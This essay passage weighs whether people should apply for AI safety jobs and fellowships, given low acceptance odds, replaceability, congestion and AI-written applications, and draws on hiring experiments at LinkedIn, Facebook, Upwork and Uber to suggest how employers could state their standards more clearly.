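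### Putting a price on one application

Pivotal, the research fellowship that accepts about 3% of applicants, has published a calculator for people who find such figures discouraging. It treats an application as a bet:

expected value = chance of acceptance × (stipend and expenses + intangible value − income given up) + value of information − cost of applying

The intangible value includes benefits to the applicant, such as contacts and a route into the field, as well as the good the fellowship does for the world. The value of information is a nominal £10 for what people learn by applying. Pivotal illustrates the formula with two invented applicants:

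| | Undergraduate | Early-career professional |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 2% | 10% |
| Stipend and expenses | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Intangible value | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Income given up | £3,000 | £16,000 |
| Cost of applying | £80 (4 hours at £20) | £180 (3 hours at £60) |
| Expected value | £180 | −£20 |

The undergraduate is unlikely to get in but has little to lose. A 2% chance of gaining £12,500 is worth £250, and adding £10 and subtracting £80 leaves £180. The professional is five times as likely to get in but would give up a good salary. Applying is worthwhile for them only if they keep the application down to two hours, which raises its expected value to £40, or qualify for the senior stipend, which is £2,000 higher and raises it to £180.

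Neither example accounts for replaceability. Suppose the undergraduate assumes the next applicant would do equally good work, and so sets the whole intangible value to zero. Replaceability doesn't justify removing all of it, because it includes contacts and career benefits. Even then, the expected value falls from £180 to £20 but stays positive, so full replaceability alone doesn't make this application a mistake.

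The remaining £20 is a private gain, though, because the runner-up will receive the stipend if the undergraduate doesn't. An undergraduate who cared only about the effect on the world would see no benefit in applying, which takes four hours of their own time and a few minutes of a reviewer's. But most people also need an income, and it is reasonable for them to count it.

Replaceability matters much more to the professional than to a student with no better plans for the summer, who can largely ignore it. If the place had no intangible value, accepting it would cost the professional £8,500, so they would turn it down and their application would have wasted their time. Anyone who would take a large pay cut only because of the good they expect to do needs to know how much of that good would happen anyway.

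Pivotal ends by advising readers to trust their gut and apply if the answer is "don't apply" but that feels wrong, and to trust the numbers and apply if the answer is "apply" but they feel unsure. This advice favours applying, and a fellowship benefits from having more applicants to choose from. But Pivotal does describe someone who probably shouldn't apply, a person with a 1% chance and a strong job who values their time at £100 an hour and isn't sure they want a career in AI safety.

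### A discouraged applicant replies

The person whose discouragement had helped prompt the calculator replied that it understated the case against applying. They expected some applicants to have a good chance and most to have almost none.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 35 places. Seventy of them have a 45% chance each, and the other 930 have a chance of about 0.4%. The average is 3.5%, but nobody's own chance is close to that. With the undergraduate's other figures, applying is worthwhile at any chance above about 0.6%. The 930 would therefore each lose about £23 on average by applying, while the 70 would each gain more than £5,000. Applicants who don't know which group they belong to should apply even if they think they have only a 1% chance of being among the 70. This calculation is a good reason not to apply only for people who can be fairly sure they are in the larger group, and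 most people judge their own abilities too poorly to be that sure. More precise job advertisements would help some of them work out which group they are in.

The applicant was also sending as many applications as they had energy for, so this one took the place of another, perhaps to somewhere with better odds. Pivotal answered that the value people put on their time already accounts for this. The undergraduate's four hours bring an expected £260 before costs, or £65 an hour, so they should apply unless they have a better use for the time.

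Rejection is demoralising too, and Pivotal again suggested adjusting the hourly value placed on time. Someone who enjoys applying might use £5, and someone who finds it extremely unpleasant might use £200. At that rate, the undergraduate's application is worth −£540. Pivotal's answer therefore concedes that for some people the strain of applying outweighs everything else in the formula.

Finally, the applicant pointed out that most rejections come without feedback and teach very little. *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026) describes a New Zealand survey in which 40% of respondents had received little or no feedback when they were unsuccessful. Interviews are more informative, so applicants learn more by applying for jobs where they have a reasonable chance of getting one. Applying for those jobs also makes them more likely to receive several offers at about the same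 time, which they can then compare. The applicant was still unsure whether to apply to Pivotal and thought they might do it anyway.

### What happens when everyone applies more?

Each application also takes some of the employer's time and slightly lowers every other applicant's chances. This harm to others is called *congestion*, and it can make advice that is good for one person bad when many people follow it.

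If 1,000 equally able job-seekers each apply for five of 100 posts, each post gets 50 applications and each person has about a 10% chance of a job. Someone who sends 20 applications while the rest send five raises their chance to about 33%. But if everyone sends 20, they all have about a 10% chance again. At two hours each, the applications now take 40,000 hours in total instead of 10,000. Each post gets 200 applications and looks four times as competitive, although the number of job-seekers hasn't changed. A candidate who mistook the extra applications for extra job-seekers might well conclude that they weren't needed.

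Each employer would benefit from seeing more people who might suit it, but job-seekers would benefit only if they ended up in jobs that suited them better.

There is evidence that job-search advice can stop working in this way. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment that gave unemployed people in Denmark personalised suggestions about vacancies and occupations, and varied how many people in each region received them. Where fewer than half did, the suggestions raised recipients' earnings and working hours by 8.5–9.5%. A shorter account for IZA World of Labor, *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, gives the gain as more than 5%, and adds that where more than three-quarters of job-seekers received the advice, they did no better than people who hadn't been advised. The suggestions were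 about where to look and didn't urge people to apply more often, but they seem to have lost their value because too many people were competing for the same vacancies.

An experiment on an online freelance market tested the opposite policy, discouraging applications. The platform closed some job posts to new applicants after 50 active applications or five days, but employers could reopen them with one click. Horton and Vasserman, in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, report that the trial covered 46,000 posts over four months, half of them capped, and that only about 7% of employers did so. The cap reduced applicants by 11% overall, according to a later version of the study, *Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024), and by far more on the most crowded posts. Yet employers were just as likely to hire someone, and the cap made no detectable difference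 to wages, hours worked or employers' ratings. An application to a capped post was about 17% more likely to succeed.

Horton and Vasserman explain this with a simple model in which applicants' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of *A* applicants then has an expected quality of *A*/(*A* + 1). If 50 people have already applied, one more has about a 2% chance of being the best, but raises the expected quality of the best by only 0.0004. Almost all of the newcomer's expected gain is therefore a loss to the other 50. People who apply for the salary have no reason to care about that loss, so they apply too much. The volunteer's dilemma left out the salary, so it predicted the opposite problem, that too few people would come forward.

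A candidate who counts only their effect on the world already leaves out the good that someone else would have done in the job. The congestion argument is therefore mostly a criticism of ordinary job-seekers. It also gives the engineer's reasoning some support, because where suitable people are plentiful, an altruist should be less eager to apply than someone who just wants the job.

How well the result applies to AI safety depends on the role. *Limiting job applications in an online labor market* (2021), a blog post on market design, notes that many applicants in such a market are probably close substitutes for one another. That is a fair description of junior research, where hundreds of capable people want each place, but not of a role for which only one applicant in a thousand is good enough. By the earlier formula for unfilled roles, the 501st application for such a role still adds 61%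 as much to the chance of filling it as the first one did. An employer that stopped at 50 applications would usually find nobody good enough.

*Managing congestion in matching markets* reaches a related conclusion in theory. When applying is easy, applicants can face a "tragedy of the commons" and send many applications that nobody reads. The waste is worst when employers are scarce, and limiting the number of applications or making applying harder can leave people better off. Applicants can also waste effort by putting too much work into each application. Amber Dawn would happily spend 30 minutes on a form if everyone else did the same, but can't tell whether others are polishing their answers for hours, so polishes too.

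### More applications, and more of them written by AI

Job applications have become much more numerous across the labour market. The recruiting software company Ashby analysed more than 100 million of them and found that the number per hire had tripled since 2021. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, reports that it rose from about 100 in early 2021 to 291 now. HR Dive adds that candidates are about half as likely to reach an interview as five years ago. It also reports data from Employ, another recruiting company, showing that applications per job rose from 207 in 2024 to 258 in 2025.

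AI tools are part of the reason employers receive so many applications. According to Fortune (2025), three in four American job-seekers use AI to polish their applications, and LinkedIn received an average of 11,000 applications a minute in June 2025. Some people use software that applies for them.

Applications haven't risen everywhere. BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals* reports that employers using the recruiting software iCIMS averaged only 31 applicants per open role, and that applications fell by 10% in April 2026 while job openings rose. All these companies count only their own customers' vacancies, which may explain much of the difference. The head of the hiring platform Greenhouse, which counted 2,539 applicants for every ten jobs, told Royle (2026), in *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants*, that most of those applicants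 were pursuing the same famous companies.

Employers can discard hopeless applications quickly, so volume alone may not do them much harm. The problem is worse if they can no longer tell which applications are hopeless. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes LinkedIn's chief executive describing "a sea of applicants" who "look pretty similar".

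*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured this loss of information in coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Before AI writing tools became common, a proposal written specifically for the job was a sign of effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. Making a proposal one standard deviation more specific improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, when prices ran from $30 to $250. After the tools spread, specific proposals no longer predicted success, and employers paid much less attention to them.

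Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any information from proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Their estimates also show that a good signal can matter more than a large pool. The correlation between proposals and ability was 0.55, which is a *reliability of selection* of about 0.30. The workers' other visible characteristics, such as platform ratings, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. In the hiring model used earlier, an employer choosing from 100 applicants with a reliability of 0.03 would do slightly worse than one choosing from three with a reliability of 0.30. If people apply more widely by sending AI-written forms that all read alike, employers could end up with far more applicants and weaker hires.

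Safety organisations rely less on cover letters than the employers on Freelancer.com did, because they also use work tests and interviews. But they still have to choose whom to test and interview. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, another study of Freelancer.com, that the correlation between tailored cover letters and replies from employers fell by 52% after the platform introduced an AI tool for writing them. Employers began to rely more on work histories. If safety organisations do the same, they will disadvantage people who are new to the field, including engineers who have spent their careers elsewhere. Years of experience are also a poor guide to performance, as Sackett and colleagues found.

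### Unlikely to be hired, or easy to replace?

Low odds and wasted time can be good reasons not to apply, but they have nothing to do with replaceability. For someone who cares only about the results of the work, and leaving aside what each candidate would do otherwise:

value of applying = chance of being hired × what you would add over the runner-up − time spent by you and the employer

A poor fit reduces the first term, and replaceability reduces the second. Suppose a form takes two hours, the employer spends ten minutes on it, and the job involves 4,000 hours of work. If an hour is worth the same to everyone, applying pays when you would outperform the runner-up by at least this much:

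| Your chance of being hired | Lead over the runner-up needed to justify applying |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 0.2% | 27% |

In the earlier example of a job where output varies widely between people, the person hired produced about 20% more than the runner-up. Given that gap, a candidate with a 2% chance of getting the job should apply, but one with a 0.2% chance probably shouldn't, unless they expect to learn something useful or need the salary.

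You can tell the two reasons apart by imagining that the job will stay empty unless you get it. If you still wouldn't apply, because you lack a qualification the employer insists on or because the form would take a week, your reason is poor fit or the effort of applying, and it doesn't depend on who else applies. If you would apply, you are relying on replaceability, and you need some evidence about who else would do the job.

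People often give two reasons together for not applying: they would never get the job, and they might take it from someone better. The more certain they are of the first, the less the second matters, because a candidate with a 0.2% chance will displace somebody only once in 500 applications. The engineer thought the requirements were a fair match and would surely have applied if nobody else had been available, so the hour or two needed to fill in the form was not what stopped them.

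## Is turning down an offer different from not applying?

Suppose the engineer had applied and the non-profit had offered them the job. They could still argue that somebody else would do it just as well, but they could now ask the employer whether that is true instead of guessing about strangers.

Mistakes also do more harm at this stage. In the earlier hiring model, when the first choice declines, the expected ability of the person hired falls a hundred times as much as when an average applicant doesn't apply, because that applicant had only a 1% chance of getting the job. If there is no runner-up, the employer may lose all the work the candidate would have done.

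### What to ask the employer

The forum user who had applied for no jobs in the movement for many years wondered how a top candidate could ever know how far ahead they were, or whether the runner-up was two or three rejections away from capabilities work. Someone replied that thinking about it alone at home wouldn't help and that talking to the organisation probably would. Sometimes the answer would be as simple as "there is no runner-up". These questions cover most of what a candidate needs to know:

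- Is there someone you would hire if I said no, and are they still available?
- How close was the decision?
- If there is nobody else, would you search again or leave the post empty?
- Could you hire both of us?
- Do you know what the runner-up is doing now, and what they will do if they don't get this job?

At an effective altruism conference in Boston, Todd suggested also asking how large a donation the organisation would accept in place of the hire. When 80,000 Hours asked 12 organisations this about their most recent hires, the answers averaged $126,000 to $505,000 a year, which Todd thought might be too high. A candidate who asks this should specify whether the alternative is hiring the runner-up or leaving the job unfilled, since the answers could be very different.

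The employer will know least about the runner-up's plans. A runner-up who would take a capabilities job if rejected has good reason not to tell a safety organisation, and may have discussed their savings or other applications in confidence. Many application forms let candidates agree to share their details with other potential employers, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring in the field. That permission helps an employer recommend a runner-up elsewhere, but it doesn't cover telling a rival candidate about them. Someone with an offer can probably expect to hear, at most, something like "we have a strong second choice, and we think they have other offers".

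An employer that has just made an offer wants the candidate to accept it, and "nobody else came close" is flattering and persuasive. The employer may sincerely believe this and still be wrong. A recruiter with more than six years' experience at the Centre for Effective Altruism could not remember a round in which the top two candidates were indistinguishable, and said the gap very often seemed large. But recruiters see the gap in scores, and in the hiring model only a quarter of that gap, on average, reflects a real difference between the candidates. Employers also have no particular reason to consider what the runner-up would achieve somewhere else. It is therefore better to ask "Did anyone else meet your standard?" and "What happened the last time someone turned you down?" than "How much better am I?", because the employer can answer the first two questions with facts.

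### Three possible answers

Suppose you would do 100 units of good in the job and a close runner-up would do 98. The runner-up's fallback is worth 40 if they have good options in safety, 0 if they would take an ordinary job and minus 20 if they would go into capabilities work. The earlier test, which compares both people's results and both people's fallbacks, gives the gain from accepting:

| What the employer tells you | Gain from accepting if your fallback is worth 30 | Gain from accepting if your fallback is worth 0 |
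|---|---|---|
| There is no runner-up, and the post would stay empty | 70 | 100 |
| The runner-up is close and has good options | 12 | 42 |
| The runner-up is close and would take an ordinary job | −28 | 2 |
| The runner-up is close and would go into capabilities work | −48 | −18 |

If there is no runner-up, declining an offer doesn't help anyone else get the job, so it is justified only if the candidate's fallback is worth more than the job itself. Employers report that sometimes there is no runner-up. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) says that when Coefficient Giving offered him a job, he was told no other candidate was left if he refused. A year later, his team wanted to hire three or four more grantmakers, and he expected that anyone who declined an offer would most likely leave the team with one fewer grantmaker. He thought the main reason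 was a small pool, since most people who could do the job would rather stay in research. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* makes the same prediction about the 2026 round and adds that the funder routinely hires fewer people per round than it planned.

The same pattern appears in *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), a Q&A about jobs at the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy. Eli Rose, one of those answering, had often had the impression that the team would hire nobody if the top one to three candidates vanished. A colleague who had run about four hiring rounds there agreed that without those candidates it would have made no hires, or significantly fewer.

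All these reports come from one funder, whose staff made them while recruiting. Rose also admitted, with some uncertainty, that the hiring standard had probably been a little too high, which recruiters have no obvious motive to say. A commenter on the 2026 post argued that an organisation isn't short of talent if it turns away even one qualified person and leaves a supposedly vital role open. That may be true of the organisation, but if it would reject everyone else, rightly or wrongly, the role still stays empty when a candidate declines.

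If the runner-up is close and has good options, it is usually better to accept, because declining would give the job to someone almost as good but take them away from their other work. Todd said in Boston that he had seen this happen: someone didn't take a job because they thought they were replaceable, and the employer then had to take somebody from another high-impact role. He didn't say how many cases there were, though Wiblin's move from the Centre for Effective Altruism to 80,000 Hours seems to be one. It is probably most common in senior hiring, where the best replacement tends to have an important job already. The person who declines may never hear about the loss, because it happens at a different organisation. However, the gain from accepting disappears if somebody else would have done the runner-up's other job nearly as well.

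Declining makes most sense when the runner-up is nearly as good, has poor alternatives and would get the job instead. Some runners-up do seem to be in this position. In the summer of 2026, someone matching experienced operations staff with AI safety organisations spoke to about 100 people and found that many strong candidates had come second in hiring rounds without the employer recommending them to anyone else. A steady person with a funded project of their own could reasonably leave the job to one of these candidates.

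For the engineer, whose fallback was worth close to 0, accepting is still slightly better than declining if the runner-up would take an ordinary job. Accepting is worse if the runner-up would go into capabilities work, unless another engineer would have done nearly as much harm in that job. In that case, the two choices are about equally good.

Before declining, a candidate can ask the employer to recommend the runner-up to other organisations, or to look for money to hire both. Either would help the runner-up without losing the work the first-choice candidate would do, and one conversation is enough to find out whether the employer is willing.

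### The cost of refusing late

The runner-up may no longer be available by the time a candidate declines. Cotra and colleagues explained that hiring at Open Philanthropy often took two to three months, and a good second choice may accept something else during a wait like that. In the table, someone with a fallback worth 30 does 28 units more good by declining if the runner-up would otherwise take an ordinary job. If the runner-up has gone and the post stays empty, declining does 70 units less good. Declining is therefore better only if the runner-up has more than about a 71% chance of still taking the job. Runners-up with poor alternatives are more likely to be still available, but it is worth asking the employer to check.

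When a candidate turns down an offer late, the employer can also have to restart its search. The person matching operations staff with employers found in July that organisations had filled only 7 of 27 senior operations vacancies over the previous six months, though they filled some others soon afterwards. Many of the searches had lasted at least four months. In extreme cases, the search had taken up the equivalent of one full-time employee for several months in a team of fewer than ten.

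Candidates who might decline an offer can help by warning the employer. A recruiter at Open Philanthropy said that refusals were fairly uncommon, and that surprising ones tended to delay hiring more. The recruiter was happy for people to apply even if they had less than a 10% chance of accepting, but hoped that by the later stages they would be at least 50% likely to accept.

Mendel gave candidates a way to withdraw before receiving an offer. Anyone who was applying because of the shortage, but would drop out if there were enough other good applicants, could say so on the form. If the team found more qualified people than it could hire, it would tell these candidates, and there would be "no hard feelings" if they withdrew. This lets the employer keep candidates it may need, while sparing those it doesn't need from having to refuse a firm offer. The arrangement depends on the employer being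 willing to admit that it has enough good applicants.

### Would you really step aside?

A candidate who worries about displacing someone might still follow Michael and Akash's advice to just apply, and plan to turn down an offer if the runner-up turns out to need the job more.

Few people are likely to turn down an offer because someone else is probably better. One forum commenter pointed out that this takes unusual fortitude after applying for more than 20 roles and finally getting an offer, especially if the job is enjoyable and prestigious. The forum user who asked about runners-up compared an offer to winning a one-in-a-thousand lottery for a dream job while worrying about money, and thought it would be hard to judge objectively then. There seem to be no figures on how many people decline for this reason.

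How much this matters depends on what the candidate expects to find. Suppose someone with a fallback worth 30 thinks that, if they get an offer, there is a 10% chance of no runner-up, a 30% chance of a close runner-up with good options and a 60% chance of a close runner-up who would otherwise take an ordinary job. If they always stepped aside in the last case, an offer would be worth 10.6 units on average. If they always accepted, it would be worth −6.2. To come out ahead, they would have to step aside at least 37% of the time in the last case. Someone who knows they would accept regardless of what the employer said about the runner-up should count the offer as worth −6.2 and think about the runner-up before applying.

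### Promising money to employers who reject you

The same forum user passed on a suggestion for letting employers consider, before they make an offer, what a candidate would do without the job. The candidate would set aside some money and tell every organisation they applied to that, if none of them made an offer, the money would go wherever those organisations preferred. The candidate could also offer time for volunteering or coaching, and promise to keep applying for jobs for a year and not to work on capabilities. An employer choosing between two similar candidates would then know that one of them would do something useful without the job.

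The user couldn't afford a sum large enough to matter much, but thought it might break a tie. Someone replied that they knew of at least one organisation that valued a very good candidate at much more than $500,000. Even for junior hires, the small survey of the movement's leaders put the typical gap between first and second choice at $50,000, so a promise of $10,000 would change the decision only if the employer thought the two were almost equal. The promise would also influence each employer less as the candidate applied more widely. If ten employers had an equal say, each would direct only $1,000, and only if all ten rejected the candidate.

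The promise could even backfire, because giving up savings for the cause shows the commitment that safety organisations look for when hiring. The employer also learns nothing from it about the runner-up, whose fallback matters just as much. An employer could ask all its finalists about their alternatives, but if it favoured those with the worst ones, every finalist would have a reason to make theirs sound bad.

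A candidate with a good alternative can tell the employer about it and say they would be content to lose to a close rival. People who want a job have little reason to say this unless it is true, so the employer can probably believe them even though no money is involved.

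## What information would help the right people apply?

The engineer who closed the page didn't know how many suitable people usually apply or how good an applicant has to be, and the employer could have supplied both facts. Misjudging the number of suitable applicants can leave a role empty, as the volunteer's dilemma showed, and misjudging the standard can keep out people the employer would have hired. Economists have tested the effects of giving job-seekers this kind of information. They studied ordinary jobs, and most participants presumably wanted work for themselves rather than the best person for the post, so the results may not apply to the engineer.

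### Showing how many people have applied

*The More You Know* (Gee, 2017) analyses a 16-day experiment on LinkedIn in March 2012, using data on 2.3 million members. A randomly chosen quarter of them saw how many people had already applied for each job they looked at, and the rest saw the same advertisements without the count.

Seeing the count made people 3.5% more likely to finish an application, which is only about one extra application for every 1,100 people who looked at a job. Gee found no consistent difference between high and low counts, although a large number might have been expected to put people off. She thinks that seeing any count may have made a job feel less uncertain, and part of her evidence is that the effect on finished applications was larger for women and for newer members. People seem to have reacted to the size of the count in different ways. Among members who saw the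 counts and applied for some jobs but not others, almost half applied more often when the count was high, and the rest applied less often.

The LinkedIn data also give candidates a reason to distrust such counts. For jobs on employers' own websites, LinkedIn counted everyone who clicked the button to apply. Where Gee could track whether people finished applying, 10.6% of those who viewed a job started an application but only 2.5% finished one within a day. If the same share of people who clicked finished applying on employers' websites, a count of 162 would mean about 40 applications.

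Facebook ran three similar experiments on its job board in 2019. Some users saw a range for the number of applications beneath a vacancy, such as 5 to 20. If there were fewer than five, they saw a note that they could be among the first to apply. Bhole, Fradkin and Horton (2021), in *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search*, pooled about 29 million observations, one for each user in each experiment. Applications rose by 0.59% overall and by 3.8% for vacancies with fewer than five applicants, while vacancies with 51 to 200 applicants received slightly fewer. Unlike LinkedIn, Facebook showed this information in the list of vacancies, where people could compare jobs before opening one. Bhole and colleagues think this is probably why its users moved towards the less crowded jobs.

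The extra applications don't seem to have been much worse than the others. Employers contacted and interviewed applicants from both groups at about the same rate, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.5% in the share they contacted. Gee could not make a similar comparison because she could match fewer than 3,000 people to a job at a firm they had applied to.

*Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search* (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026), the published version of the Facebook study, adds a survey of 1,189 people, who chose between imaginary jobs with different wages and numbers of applicants. They preferred jobs with fewer applicants. When Fradkin and colleagues also gave them an estimate of their chance of an offer, that preference weakened by about 40%, which suggests that much of it came from concern about their own odds.

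Someone worried about replaceability has another reason to prefer the less crowded job, because it is more likely that nobody else suitable has applied. But the forum user who had applied for no jobs in the movement for many years thought that crowded jobs could be safe too. In their view, a job with no other applicants was obviously safe to take, and one with hundreds of good applicants was fairly safe, because nobody was likely to beat that many people by luck. They saw more danger of displacing someone better when the number of applicants was between those extremes.

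The earlier hiring model doesn't support this. With a *reliability of selection* of 0.25, the top-ranked candidate is expected to beat the runner-up by 0.56 standard deviations if there is one suitable rival, 0.27 if there are nine and 0.18 if there are 99. The lead keeps shrinking as the pool grows, so a medium-sized pool is no worse than a large one. A low count of suitable rivals is therefore a good reason to apply, while a high count means the gain is probably smaller.

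A high applicant count may still discourage altruists more than it discouraged LinkedIn's members, because it makes them doubt both their chances and their usefulness. Half of the LinkedIn jobs had 26 applicants or fewer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people react to the 400 to 700 applicants that AI safety organisations mention in their rejection emails. An employer that published only a total that high could easily drive away the people it wants.

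### How many past applicants were good enough?

The number of past applicants who met the employer's standard would be much more useful. Suppose 400 people applied last time and a similar 400 are likely to apply next time. If four of them met the standard last time, a candidate who also meets it has only about a 2% chance of being the only applicant who does, compared with 37% if just one met it.

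A single hiring round gives only a rough estimate of the share of applicants who are good enough. If one in 400 was, the true rate could easily be three times as high. That is still better than the guess most candidates rely on now. MATS already publishes how many people reached each stage of its selection. Other employers could add one sentence to their job advertisements saying how many people applied last time, how many were good enough, and whether they hired as many as they wanted.

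Employers could also describe the people they have hired. Describing a range of backgrounds would be more helpful than describing a typical one, because readers may treat a typical profile as a requirement. If one successful applicant had spent ten years in the civil service and another had just finished a physics degree, the employer should mention both.

An employer that is short of candidates can say so, as Coefficient Giving did when it extended its deadline. But almost every employer would like more applicants, so readers may discount the claim. The same forum user said they would find research by people with no stake in the hiring more reassuring than general advice. On Facebook, the count came from the job board rather than the employer, and the message about being among the first to apply disappeared once five people had applied. A job board for AI safety could similarly mark vacancies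 that few people had clicked on, though its count would miss anyone who went straight to the employer's website. Several candidates might then respond to the same notice, but an employer that was short of applicants would welcome them.

### Stating the standard

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (2022) calls it a "frequently cited yet unsubstantiated" claim that men apply for a job when they meet 60% of the requirements, while women wait until they meet them all. The claim still led to a useful experiment on what happens when employers are clearer about whom they want.

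Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (*When to Apply?*, 2021) wrote to 1,083 freelancers on the website Upwork and offered them a choice of two one-hour jobs, one paying $70 and the other, for experts, paying $150. All the freelancers had taken a test of management or analytical skills and displayed their scores. Everyone read a general description of the expert job, which asked for relevant expertise and good writing. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that most successful applicants would probably have a test score above a certain level, and a third read that the employer invited people with that score to apply. Just under a quarter of the freelancers had scored that high.

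Among women with the required score, 6% applied for the expert job after reading the general description and 29% after reading the invitation. Qualified men applied at about the same rate whichever version they saw, between 19% and 23%. The invitation also lowered the application rate among people below the required score by about seven percentage points. The total number of applications didn't rise, but a larger share came from qualified people.

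The increase among women looks smaller in absolute numbers. The experiment included only about 100 qualified women, roughly 33 in each group, so the number who applied rose from about two to about ten. In an earlier online experiment with 1,502 people, stating the standard narrowed the gap between men's and women's estimates of their chances of promotion, but had no clear effect on who was willing to apply for it. A later experiment had a stronger result. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why clear job descriptions matter for gender equality* (2024), stating the desired test score raised applications from qualified women from 42% to as much as 62%, and more of the qualified men applied too.

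Coffman and colleagues found that women tended to rate their own ability lower than equally able men did, and to think that the standard for any applicant was higher. The second belief affects how replaceable candidates of either sex think they are, because someone who overestimates the standard will assume that the employer has plenty of even better applicants.

Coffman and colleagues suggest that the invitation may also have worked by reassuring people who were unsure whether applying was the right thing to do, which fits the engineer well. The plain statement about successful applicants had a smaller effect on qualified women than the invitation did, though the difference could be due to chance. People who hold back out of consideration for others may respond better to "we would like you to apply if you have done this" than to a description of the average recruit.

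The engineer can use the standard to judge whether they are good enough, but not how many other applicants are. If the employer uses *threshold hiring*, the standard is all the engineer needs to know, because they won't take anyone else's place. If there is only one post, they also need to know how many past applicants met the standard.

### Removing requirements that aren't required

In *Words matter*, Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein (2024) took the opposite approach and cut material from advertisements. They randomly showed 60,000 people one of two versions of the advertisements for more than 600 corporate jobs at Uber. The shorter version left out optional and unnecessary qualifications, such as a preference for a PhD, and adjectives such as "excellent" in "excellent coding skills". Applications rose by 7%, with similar increases among men and women.

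The effect on quality is harder to judge. Coffman and colleagues describe an earlier version of the study in which women who answered the original advertisements were more skilled on average than the men, but women who answered the shorter ones were not. The shorter advertisements may have attracted less skilled women, more skilled men or both. An advertisement may list qualifications the employer can do without, so a worried candidate's competitors may not have them all either.

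| Experiment | Number of applications | Quality of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn showed how many people had applied | Finished applications up 3.5% | Unknown, because there were too few data on hires |
| Facebook showed how many people had applied | Up 0.59% overall and 3.8% for the least crowded jobs | No detectable change in employers' responses |
| Upwork advertisement invited people with a stated score | No increase | More qualified women and fewer unqualified applicants |
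| Uber advertisements dropped optional requirements | Up 7% | The skills gap between women and men narrowed |

An AI safety organisation that already gets 500 applications would gain most from the Upwork approach. It can't copy that approach exactly, because candidates don't have a public test score for research judgement, but it can still set specific requirements. Coffman and colleagues give the example of a university that tells staff they need a book accepted by a reputable press and at least four articles or chapters to get tenure. An employer that needs someone to work without much supervision could ask for people who have chosen, planned and finished a project lasting several months. It could also publish an old work test with an answer that passed and one that narrowly failed, so that potential applicants could compare their own attempts.

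The stated standard has to be the one the employer uses. On Upwork, the test score made up 70% of the hiring formula. An advertisement that asks for six years' experience is just as clear, but years of experience are a poor predictor of performance, so it could discourage people who would do the job well.

### Is "when in doubt, apply" good advice?

To counter self-doubt, many advertisements urge people to apply even if they are unsure or don't meet every requirement. This helps strong candidates who would otherwise give up over one missing qualification. The usual complaint from applicants, and Scott Alexander's about the grantmaking advertisements, is that this encouragement can hide what the employer really wants. People with no chance then spend hours on a form, while people with exactly the right experience can't tell from the advertisement that they are unusually well suited.

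Suppose 1,000 people read an advertisement and 60 of them meet the employer's real standard. If half of each group would apply anyway, the employer gets 30 suitable applicants and 470 unsuitable ones. An encouraging sentence that makes everyone 10% more likely to apply adds three suitable applicants and 47 unsuitable ones. A clear standard that makes suitable people 10% more likely to apply, and everyone else 10% less likely, also adds three suitable applicants but removes 47 unsuitable ones. These percentages are invented, but the Upwork results changed in the same directions. The clear standard also avoids adding to the congestion that already wastes much of applicants' time.

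An employer can use both kinds of wording if the encouragement is about particular requirements. It might write that applicants must have managed people, that a background in machine learning is useful but not necessary, and that anyone unsure whether their management experience counts should apply. This reassures applicants only where the reassurance is accurate. It also avoids the opposite mistake of stressing that the organisation hires only the very best, which the forum member who kept hearing the replaceability argument warned against.

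### Asking particular people

An employer can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing to people to ask them to apply. The same forum member advised organisations to have a low bar for reaching out. Someone who gets a personal message has less reason to assume that the employer has enough people like them, because an employer with plenty of good candidates would be unlikely to write.

Coffman and colleagues wrote to every freelancer individually, and worried that the message alone would convince people that they were qualified. So they offered two jobs and studied who chose the harder one. Because everyone received a message, the experiment can't show how much difference personal contact made.

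Invitations help only people the employer has heard of, and personal connections are already the surest way into many safety jobs. The software engineer, who has been reading about AI risk alone, is unlikely to get one. Employers can reach more people by asking career advisers, course organisers and fellowship mentors for names, but they still need an open advertisement for everyone else. An invitation is also less informative if the employer has sent it to 300 people. Someone worried about replaceability can reasonably ask how many others received it, and a considerate employer would give the number in the message.

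### Passing on people who narrowly missed

Better information can also help candidates who worry about what happens to the runner-up. The newcomer who reviewed the field's hiring documents in April 2026 suggested several easy improvements for fellowships. A rejection email could list similar programmes that are open or about to open. A programme that turned someone down only for lack of space could tell them they had met its standard. Programmes could let applicants who narrowly missed a place elsewhere go straight to an interview, or keep a shared database of promising people they had rejected. Many candidates already give permission to share their details, and the reviewer thought organisations could make more use of it.

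These measures would change the answer for some candidates. In the earlier example, if the runner-up's only alternative to safety work is an ordinary job, your taking the job does more good than harm only if they have more than a 50% chance of finding safety work. If referrals raise that chance from 40% to 60%, your taking the job does 4 units of good instead of 4 units of harm, as long as the runner-up doesn't displace someone else. An employer that regularly finds safety jobs for its runners-up should say so in its advertisements, so that people worried about displacing someone see it before they decide whether to apply.

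A shared database could also improve selection. Averaging two independent assessments, each with a reliability of 0.25, gives a reliability of 0.40, provided they measure the same ability. But similar programmes may need different people. The reviewer pointed out that someone who is a poor match for MATS may suit the Astra Fellowship, which is also a research programme, or the other way round. Employers would also have to keep making their own assessments, because if they all relied on the first organisation's score, a candidate who had one bad day could lose their chance everywhere.
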